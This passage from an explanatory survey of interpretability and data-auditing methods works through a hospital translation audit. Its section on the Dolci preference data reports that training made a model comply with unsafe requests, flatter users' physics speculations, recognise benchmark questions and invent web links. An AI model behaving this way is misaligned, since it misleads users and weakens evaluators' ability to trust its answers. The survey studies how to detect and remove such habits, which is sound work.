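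Features with completely random directions also did well on one test. At one setting, the best single random feature detected concepts such as the topic of a news article with 70% average accuracy, the same as the best trained feature. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

However, the soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction), which still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the full vector. The versions with a completely random part reproduced only about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder, and scored lower on editing facts. Training therefore does help, but a high score for labels is poor evidence that it has. Korznikov and colleagues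 present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check whether the autoencoders recovered them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four still reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The directions they found were almost always the most common ones. An auditor looking for a rare concept, such as a change of dose, might therefore find no feature for it even if the model represents it. The simulation unrealistically assumes that concepts occur independently, but the researchers expect directions to be harder to recover from real activations.

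*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for learned features. It used them to match terms with the same meaning, such as terms from different medical vocabularies, and compared them with a random dictionary of 131,072 features. On the medical tasks, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of how highly the right match ranked. The random dictionary did worse than the plain activations. The comparison was not perfectly even, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to calibrate them, but this kind of task still seems to separate learned features from random ones.

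### Do features beat ordinary probes?

If features correspond to concepts, they should make good inputs for a classifier, especially when examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 questions. For each question, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They compared this classifier with five standard ones trained directly on the activations.

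They also imitated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner would choose the features for 14 of the 113 questions. Including the features among the options slightly lowered average test performance. The features gave no meaningful benefit when training examples were scarce (as few as two), when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They also tended to do worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

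An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack, and an imperfect reconstruction loses some of the information they do contain. For the gender of "Ärztin", a probe on the original activations is a better choice than one on the features.

Features have also done poorly at steering a model towards a chosen concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of methods for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a particular language. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

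### Do the same features return in another training run?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. If a feature from one run has no counterpart in the other, the auditor has reason to doubt that it is a basic unit of the model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but many features appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

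The unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them barely changed the predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Their labels tended to describe spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels and 11.3% of those for stable features. An auditor therefore has more reason to doubt a feature for "words ending in -in" than one for a type of phrase.

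Although the unstable features differed between runs, as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they are not pure noise. Two maps of the same field can likewise use different axes. An auditor could therefore study a group of related features instead of relying on one.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet the smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest one. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

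Ghosh and colleagues also show that loosely matched features can have unrelated labels. One feature was labeled as medical topics, particularly cancer, while its best counterpart in the larger autoencoder was labeled as mathematical expressions and code. An auditor who reported a "medical" feature from the first autoencoder would not have found support for it in the second.

These percentages are lower than the 75% for GPT-2 partly because Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter definition of a match, which also covered the encoder. The number of features active at a time also has a large effect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Measurements on a single run could also be used to predict which features were stable, with an area under the curve of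 0.869, compared with 0.610 for predictions based only on how often a feature was active. If this holds for other models, auditors could screen features using one training run instead of several.

Changing the encoder can make dictionaries more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single encoder step with a separate optimisation for each activation, which improved agreement between dictionaries from different runs by 17.6% over the average of six standard designs. But a feature can recur in every run and still have the wrong label, so the tests with near misses are still needed.

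### Searching for concepts nobody thought to test

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that features often lose to simpler methods, but argue that the comparisons test the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Features are more useful when the researcher cannot name the concept in advance. One of their main examples, from earlier work by Movva and others, is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. The autoencoder produces a list of labelled features, and the researcher checks which ones predict clicks.

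In the hospital's case, the auditor could compare the features active in translations with invented doses with those active in correct translations. The comparison might show that a feature labelled "instructions from a medicine leaflet" is often active just before an invented dose, a concept the auditor might never have thought to train a probe for. An auditor could also compare two training datasets by the features they activate.

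Given this argument, poor results on known concepts need not rule out this use. But it is a weaker answer to the doubts about random features and unstable dictionaries, because a search through 70,000 features will turn up some that match the errors by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to look for unexpected faults in datasets, such as wrong labels and misleading correlations. They found some, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results.

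Still, a false lead does little harm if the auditor treats it as a hypothesis. Once the auditor has named the leaflet concept, they can test it on fresh notes with a probe on the original activations. They can then steer the system or retrain it without the leaflets to see whether the invented doses disappear.

### Reading out the words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a newer method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It needs neither labelled examples nor an autoencoder.

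The calculation starts from a small change to the activation *h* at some layer. The change passes through the later layers and alters the activations at the last one. The Jacobian, a table of derivatives, records how much each number at the last layer changes for each number in *h*. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a single table *J* for the layer. The score for each token is then

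scores = W · norm(J h)

where *W* holds the model's output weights and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before using them. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a certain word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps the words to which the activation tends to lead in general.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it output only the count, but the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" at intermediate layers. In another case, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code. The researchers call such representations verbalizable and compare them to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. An auditor can use the lens without accepting that comparison.

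For the hospital's note, the auditor could check whether the lens ranks "she" or "female" highly at "Ärztin". But the lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model could still write fluently and understand its input when they suppressed the representations the lens detects. A model may also process grammatical gender without them. If "female" did appear, the auditor could remove its direction and translate the note again to see whether the pronoun depended on it. If "female" did not appear, the gender might still be there in a form that only a probe would detect.

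## Which concepts does a model use when it translates?

Researchers were probing translation systems before the transformer became the usual design. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained small encoder-decoder systems on TED talks, then probed the encoder's activations for each word's part of speech and grammatical form. In two-layer systems, the probes did better on the first layer than on the second, although adding the second layer improved Arabic–Hebrew translation by up to 1.1 BLEU points. The researchers suggested that lower layers represent the form of words, while higher layers represent more of the meaning.

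Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues tested this idea with labels for meaning in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). For instance, "herself" gets different labels in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", and it would be translated differently into Spanish. In the English–French system, accuracy on these labels rose only from 87.8% in the first layer to 88.4% in the fourth. Accuracy on parts of speech rose by nearly as much, so the result is weak evidence for a division between form and meaning.

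A system trained to copy its English input scored 96.6 BLEU, but a probe on its fourth layer got only 82.1% of the meaning labels right. Always choosing each word's most common label would have scored 82.0%. Learning to translate apparently makes a system encode distinctions that copying doesn't require, but probes alone can't show whether the systems used those distinctions.

### Testing for a representation shared between languages

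Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that a language model translates by converting the source sentence into internal features shared across languages and tasks, then generating the translation from those features. The model would then need to be good at each language, but would not need a separate mechanism for each language pair.

They first checked whether skill in the two languages predicts translation quality. For source language *S* and target language *T*, they fitted

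BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β_S · skill(S) + β_T · skill(T)

where "skill" was the model's score on a multiple-choice exam in that language. Across 18 languages, this explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B, another open model. Adding a term for the product of the two skills explained almost nothing more. That term would miss many effects peculiar to a pair, such as the similarity of Spanish and Portuguese. A further test gave each language one number as a source and another as a target, and these numbers explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya. Little is therefore left for effects of particular pairs. Still, a model with a separate mechanism for every pair could show the same pattern if each mechanism worked about as well as the model knew the two languages.

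More direct evidence came from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. For each token, a head gives weights to the positions it can see and combines information from them in those proportions. To find the heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues compared the probability of a correct translation *r* after its own source sentence and after a different one:

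M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | different source)

They then estimated how much *M* would fall if a single head's activation were replaced with its activation on the different sentence. If *M* fell from 40 to 39, for example, that head's effect would be 1. Rerunning the model for every head would take too long, so they approximated each effect as the gradient of *M* multiplied by the change in the head's activation.

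They did this for all 56 directions among eight languages, with 100 sentence pairs in each. As a control, they repeated the measurement with a target sentence that translated neither source. For Llama's ten strongest heads, the average effect was 5.2 times as large with real translations as in the control. So the heads respond to the match between source and translation, rather than to just any change in the source. These heads are in the middle layers, and nearly all of the top ten ranked highly in every direction.

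### What happened when the heads were disabled

For each target language, the researchers disabled the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation, fixing each head's output at an average value. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by about twice as much as when they disabled random heads in the same layers. Both models also became worse at telling right exam answers from wrong ones, again by more than with random heads. This suggests that the heads are also useful outside translation.

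The evidence from grammar is weaker. The researchers used the MultiBLiMP test to measure how much more probable a grammatical sentence is than an ungrammatical version under each model. For Llama, disabling the ten heads reduced the average gap by 0.092, from 8.64, while disabling random heads reduced it by 0.069. For Aya, disabling random heads reduced the gap more than disabling the ten heads did. Brinton and colleagues point out that the gap shrank in all eight languages, but with random heads it also shrank in seven of the eight for each model. Heads that make the correct translation less likely provide better evidence of overlap. Disabling ten of those widened the grammar gap in every language, while disabling random heads had little average effect in that comparison.

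However, a head that is used in two tasks does not necessarily carry a language-neutral meaning. It might do something more general, such as moving information to the position where the answer begins. The researchers measured the heads only at that position, so their method would also miss what heads do earlier in the sentence.

### Learning Xhosa without translations

If a model translates through shared features, improving its Xhosa should improve its translations from Xhosa even without parallel data. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa–English sentence pairs or unpaired text. The unpaired text was 80% Xhosa, with the rest in English, French and German so that the models would not forget those languages. The table shows the BLEU scores.

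| Direction | Model | Before fine-tuning | Unpaired text | Parallel data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya-3B | 23.5 | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya-3B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| French to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 | 42.3 | 38.9 |

For translation into English, unpaired text gave Llama 99% of the gain it got from parallel data, and gave TinyAya 73%. For translation from English into Xhosa, unpaired text gave Llama only 38% of the gain, and every score was too low for practical use. The models evidently became much better at understanding Xhosa than at writing it.

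Parallel data hurt French–English translation more than unpaired text did, but the comparison is unfair because only the unpaired text included French. Neither kind of data consistently improved translation for German or Thai, which Llama already translated well.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which removing bilingual documents from pretraining roughly halved translation scores. Llama had already been pretrained, probably on many translations, and Brinton and colleagues accept that such data may be necessary for shared representations to form. Their result concerns what a model can learn later. An auditor may therefore find the cause of an error outside the parallel data. If the hospital's system is a general language model, it could have learned to write "he" after "doctor" from English text alone.

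### Separate heads for language and meaning

Independent evidence comes from *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026), which splits translation into two tasks, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. The researchers gave models five example translations without instructions, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. Putting the translations into a mixture of languages hid which language to use. Replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language hid that the answer should match the source. The researchers then restored one attention head at a time to its normal average activation and measured whether the correct next token became more likely.

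In Gemma-3-12B, fewer than 1% of the heads made a marked difference, and the language heads were mostly different from the meaning heads. The researchers gave the model a source sentence with no examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of head. The model translated about as well as it did when told to translate. When they disabled 1% of the language heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language in translations out of English. Translations into English stayed in English, probably because that is the model's default.

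The outputs of the meaning heads also worked when they came from a different translation direction, except in directions involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly. This is evidence that the mechanism is shared between languages. But each output was an average over many sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of any one of them and seems to act more like an instruction to match the source. All 20 directions had English on one side, so the results don't establish whether the mechanism depends on English.

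Together, the two studies are good evidence that models reuse the same components across languages. They don't establish whether "Ärztin" and "female doctor" produce the same internal features, or how much of a translation passes through such features. Brinton and colleagues expect that models also have mechanisms specific to translation.

### Features that start the translation

General language models sometimes fail to translate. They may instead answer the source text as if it were a question, or keep writing in the source language. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that prevent these failures in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions.

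They selected the features using 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs. They first kept features that were active in at least 60% of the prompts at the end of the source sentence, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 features. They then forced each feature to a high strength and recorded how the autoencoder's reconstruction changed. Within each layer, they looked for a single direction that summarised these changes and kept the features that matched it almost exactly, with a score above 0.95. This reduced the set to 45 features.

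This last step doesn't test whether a feature has a consistent effect on different inputs, although Wu and colleagues present it as doing so. Changing a feature's strength only adds or removes some of its fixed direction, so the input can affect the size of the change but not the line it lies along. The filter can only find features that point the same way as each other, so the evidence that they matter has to come from the interventions.

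Setting the selected features in layer 25 to zero raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points and lowered COMET by 8.5 points. Zeroing features that had failed the filter had little effect. The researchers also doubled the strength of individual features. The table shows the results for one such feature, which they had found using only Chinese translations.

| English into | Hallucination rate | With the feature doubled | COMET | With the feature doubled |
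|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% | 40.5 | 42.0 |

The language model acting as judge counted text in the wrong language, refusals, needless repetition and untranslated passages as hallucinations, along with unrelated content. With the feature doubled, the model also began more of its answers with a phrase such as "Translation:", and for Arabic the share rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. The feature therefore seems to affect whether the model starts translating, and there is little reason to expect it to keep the model from inventing a dose partway through a translation.

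The researchers tested the interventions only on translation. Setting the features to zero might also stop the model from following other instructions, in which case "translation initiation" would be too narrow a label.

They also used the features to choose fine-tuning data. From 100,000 English–Chinese pairs, they selected 20,000 that had good translations but barely activated the features, reasoning that the model had trouble recognising these as translation tasks. After fine-tuning, the hallucination rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.1% for pairs chosen only for quality and 3.6% for random pairs. COMET scores were almost the same as when pairs were chosen only for quality (83.4 against 83.3). The test set had about 900 sentences, so the improvement over choosing only for quality is about 11 fewer hallucinations.

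Features from the small Gemma model also helped choose data for a larger Gemma model, where the rate was 0.6%, compared with 4.2% for random pairs. They gave no advantage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so an auditor would have to look for such features again in each model family.

### Does the system use the word that settles a person's gender?

English often shows a person's gender only in a pronoun, while Italian marks it on the noun. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful", "he" refers to the housekeeper, so an Italian translation should use a masculine noun for "housekeeper". In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested three encoder-decoder systems on sentences like this from the WinoMT collection. Each sentence has two versions that differ only in the pronoun. One fits the gender stereotype for the job, based on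 US employment statistics, and the other goes against it.

An ordinary count of errors can fail to reveal that a system ignores the pronoun. If a system always translated "housekeeper" as feminine and "mechanic" as masculine, it would get every stereotypical sentence right and every other sentence wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Manna and colleagues therefore introduced Minimal Pair Accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both versions right, so a system that always follows stereotypes would score zero.

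| System | Correct when the stereotype fits | Correct when it does not | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% |

OPUS-MT's accuracy averages about 45% over the two versions, but it adjusted the noun correctly in only about one pair in sixteen. The systems also responded more to "he" than to "she". They used the masculine form in 59 to 72% of cases when "he" referred to someone in a stereotypically female job, but the feminine form in only 9 to 36% when "she" referred to someone in a stereotypically male job. No system produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

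The hospital could run the same test on its own notes by swapping "Ärztin" and "Arzt" and counting the pairs in which both English pronouns are right. The test requires only the system's outputs.

Manna and colleagues also measured attention from the job noun to the pronoun in the encoders. A typical sentence had 13 words, so equal attention would give each word about 0.08, and they looked for heads well above that level. OPUS-MT had one such head, in its second layer, while the other two systems had several in deeper layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads concentrated attention on feminine pronouns, while more heads attended to masculine pronouns, but more weakly.

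These patterns are difficult to interpret because the researchers studied only pairs that the systems had translated correctly. In most of those pairs, the feminine pronoun matched the stereotype and the masculine one did not, so an apparent effect of gender could be an effect of stereotype. The researchers also say they have not shown that attention to the pronoun caused the correct translation.

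A study by Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, supports that warning. They forced individual heads to give 99% of their attention to the word that settles an ambiguity, then checked whether the model more often preferred the right translation to a version with one wrong word. This improved accuracy for some heads, but the amount of attention a head normally gave to that word did not reliably indicate how it affected accuracy, perhaps because several heads can do the same job. An auditor should therefore treat an attention map as a list of heads to test. Maka and colleagues used gradients to choose the most promising heads, which cut the computing needed for such tests by more than 96%.

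### Voice, words or habit

Some sentences contain no word that indicates the speaker's gender. The English sentence "I have become a student" needs "diventata" in Italian if the speaker is a woman and "diventato" if the speaker is a man. A system that translates speech directly could choose between them based on the speaker's voice, word counts in its training data, or a general tendency to use masculine forms. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences in translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose older systems trained on a single public dataset so that they could count the words in it.

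Masculine forms made up an average of 68 to 71% of the occurrences of the words studied in the dataset. But the main system did not always choose the more common form of a word. When it wrote a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one in the training data 88% of the time.

To measure habit, the researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the decoder had only the words it had already written. They then calculated

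masculine preference = p(masculine form) / [p(masculine form) + p(feminine form)]

The average was between 0.74 and 0.81, a stronger bias than in the training data. The audio could override this bias. In one example, "diventato" made up 57% of the training occurrences of the two forms, and the decoder without audio gave it a preference of 0.85. With the woman's voice, the full system gave "diventata" a preference of 0.99.

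Finally, Conti and colleagues masked small parts of the audio to find which ones decided the gender. Hiding at most 20% of the most important parts reversed the choice in 37 to 47% of cases. In these cases, the most important word was often "I" or another word for the speaker, such as "my". The system seems to use "I" to connect the verb with the voice. The most important frequencies were those that distinguish vowels rather than those that carry the voice's pitch. However, the masked parts nearly always included some of the pitch range.

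Masking reversed 52 to 67% of feminine choices but only 19 to 25% of masculine ones. This fits a system that writes masculine forms by default and needs evidence from the voice to write feminine ones. A second type of system, a Conformer, relied less on words like "I" and followed its decoder's tendencies more closely. It got only 39 to 50% of feminine forms right, while the first system got 77 to 81% right. The study covered only 309 to 453 words per language, and newer systems may work differently. Conti and colleagues warn against treating better use of the voice as the goal, because a voice may not match the speaker's gender.

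These results suggest that removing a few biased examples of one word might not correct the gender the model assigns to it, because the bias is more general than the word counts. The test with zeros could also help explain the hospital's wrong pronoun, if its system has a separate encoder. Suppose the decoder's preference for "he" over "she" is 0.9 without the German sentence. If it drops to 0.6 with the sentence, the gender of "Ärztin" probably reaches the decoder but has too weak an effect to change the pronoun. If it stays at 0.9, the gender has no visible effect on the choice. An error count can't distinguish these cases, because the pronoun is wrong in both.

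## How can a concept be linked to the data that teach it?

An auditor who finds that the hospital's system tends to output "he" regardless of the German source text will want to know which training data caused this. The auditor can measure which concepts a dataset contains, preferably before training, or start from a concept in the trained model and search for the examples that strengthened it.

### Turning documents into feature scores

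In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to study text rather than the model that wrote it. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and compute the value of each autoencoder feature at every token. They keep each feature's highest value in the document, so a document of any length becomes a list of 65,536 scores, nearly all with a label such as "mentions of dogs". The same reader works for text by any person or model.

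Researchers can compare datasets by calculating the share of documents in which each feature is active, then ranking the features by how much their shares differ. Suppose that a feature for medicine leaflets is active in 9% of one company's training texts and 2% of another's. If few other features differ by as much as seven percentage points, this one will appear near the top of the list.

The researchers checked the method on film descriptions of known genres and on answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the five features that differed most matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For answers in an "organized" tone, one top feature had the label "Q/A transition points in educational content", so an auditor would have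 had to read some answers to understand the difference.

On real data, the method found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Having a language model read the answers and list the differences cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

### Finding odd correlations

A dataset can teach a model to connect two things that have nothing to do with each other. To find such connections, Jiang and colleagues measure how often two features *a* and *b* occur in the same document, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

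NPMI = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

The NPMI is 0 if the features occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they never occur apart. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all the Croatian documents are among those 20. By chance, we would expect 0.2 documents to have both properties, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 50 and the NPMI is about 0.85. Many pairs with high values are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning.

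One test of the method added ten documents with odd combinations, including Croatian with emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the documents found the correlations in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the documents.

They then examined 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". With new prompts, Tulu-3 tended to write the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even for programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never wrote it.

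That comparison makes the fine-tuning data the likely cause, although the researchers did not retrain Tulu-3 without those answers. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

An auditor could try the same method on parallel data, treating the German half of each pair as the prompt and the English half as the answer. A correlation between "lowering a dose" in the German and "specific amounts" in the English would be worth investigating. But the autoencoder must have features for both concepts. Jiang and colleagues used one that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations, and their document searches worked best on text similar to those conversations. An auditor might need a separate autoencoder for hospital notes.

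### Testing what preference data reward

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used features to predict what a model would learn from a dataset, then trained the model to check their predictions. They studied Dolci, an open preference dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The pairs don't record why one answer is better, so the model may learn any property that the chosen answers happen to share.

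The researchers first grouped features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 groups. They then sorted the answer pairs into 512 topics, according to which features were active in either answer. At this stage they ignored which answer was chosen, because otherwise the topics would already contain the difference they wanted to test. For each pair of answers and each feature group, they calculated

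u = (number of features active only in the chosen answer − number active only in the rejected one) / number of features in the group

A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If a group has ten features for refusing a request, and three are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, *u* is 0.2. The effect for a topic is then

Δ = average u inside the topic − average u outside it

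Subtracting the outside average corrects for differences that run through the whole dataset. For instance, chosen answers may activate more features simply because they are longer. Finally, a Welch test divides the effect by its standard error:

z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

where *s²* is the variance of *u* and *n* is the number of answer pairs, inside and outside the topic. Suppose that a topic contains 400 pairs about dangerous requests, and that *u* for refusals averages −0.15 there and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then Δ is −0.17 and *z* is about −11, which is strong evidence that the pairs on this topic reward answers that don't refuse.

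Pairing 814 feature groups with 512 topics gives more than 400,000 combinations to test, and about a thousand would have a *z* beyond ±3 by chance. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and discard any combination whose effect changes sign. About half of all chance results would survive this, but ranking the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two effects should move most of the chance results down the list.

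Another version of the test starts from groups of prompts, so it can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless ones. A count over the whole dataset would show only that refusals were common in the chosen answers.

### What the Dolci data taught

Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers before and after DPO on Dolci. The test based on answer topics predicted the changes in feature activity with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The version based on prompts, whose groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, had an R² of 0.58. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same features they had used to make the predictions.

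The most serious finding was that some pairs reward answers that comply with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests, which don't depend on features, confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. The version based on prompts pointed to four narrower habits:

- agreeing too readily with users' speculations about physics
- writing fan fiction on questionable subjects
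- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- adding web links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

All four became more common after training. An auditor could run a similar test on the preference data for a translation model. If the chosen translations of medical notes contained more specific amounts than the rejected ones, the developer might be rewarding additions such as "to 20 mg".

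### Four ways to stop a model learning a trait

Once developers know that their data teach an unwanted trait, they can intervene in training. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to do this.

| Remedy | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer leaves out examples, or single words, that score highly for the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the trait, and the developer drops this request after training |
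| Steering | The developer pushes the model's activations towards the trait |
| Reward correction | The developer subtracts a score for the trait from the reward |

A developer can prompt a model to show a trait during training in order to prevent the model from learning it. If the prompt already makes the model cheerful, the model can match a cheerful answer without much change to its weights. When the developer removes the prompt, most of the cheerfulness should disappear. Steering during training works the same way.

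The reward correction follows from a standard result about this kind of training. If *r* is the reward for an answer, the best solution gives that answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(r / β)

where β limits how far the model may move from its starting point. The corrected reward is

r′ = r − λs

where *s* measures how strongly the answer shows the trait and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that β is 1 and that a cheerful answer and a plain one are equally probable at first, with rewards of 2 and 1. Training would make the cheerful answer e¹, or 2.7, times as probable as the plain one. If *s* is 1.5 for the cheerful answer and 0 for the plain one, a λ of 0.5 reduces the first reward to 1.25, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. With a λ of 1, the cheerful answer would become the less probable of the two, even if it had earned part of its reward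 by being more accurate. DPO has no separate reward, so the researchers apply the correction where the training compares the probabilities of the two answers.

To test the remedies, they planted five traits, one at a time, in about 5% of the prompts. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into answers. For each trait, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 13,680 new preference pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one did not. It also rewrote about 87,000 answers in the earlier fine-tuning data, because DPO can hardly strengthen a trait that a model never shows. This was enough to teach every trait; for example, goblins appeared in half of the model's answers on one set of tests.

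Inoculation prompting, steering and reward correction all reduced the traits substantially in most cases. Filtering was less reliable. In this experiment it removed single words, because removing whole examples would have undone the planting of the traits. That suits a trait like mentioning goblins, but cheerfulness or overconfidence affects the whole answer, and much of it remains after the most obvious words are removed. Similarly, word filtering might help against the added phrase "to 20 mg" but not against a general habit of adding detail.

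The test was easier than a real case because the researchers knew which trait to suppress. They also measured that trait with a direction built from example answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the planted data.

### Results on the original data

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the remedies on habits that the model had learned from Dolci without anyone planting them, and the ranking changed. DPO had made the model use more bold type, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines and tables. Word filtering and reward correction worked best against these habits, because particular tokens produce the formatting. Both methods brought the rates back towards their earlier levels with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

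However, suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed others. For example, a probe for bold type behaved more like a probe for formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the formatting less, perhaps because each feature covers only some of the contexts in which bold type occurs.

The researchers tested refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Reward correction was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers weakened the direction it used, so the same steering had less effect later. Steering worked better on the rejected answers, where the data discouraged refusals.

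The four narrower habits were the hardest to change. The best remedy for each reduced the habit on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. For fan fiction, the researchers removed the matching preference pairs, but the habit still grew during DPO. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. An audit of a single dataset can therefore identify a real cause but miss a more important one in data from another training stage.

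### From a concept back to the examples

To find the source of the masculine default in the hospital's system, an auditor could use an ordinary influence function. But that requires a particular output, such as "before he went home", and the top of the ranking often consists of texts that share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction *v* that represents a concept. For the hospital, *v* could be the difference between the average activations for masculine and feminine nouns. The strength of the concept in a text *x* is

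f(x) = v · h(x)

where *h(x)* is the activation. By the same derivation as before, giving training example *k* more weight changes this strength at the rate

influence of k on the concept = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k)

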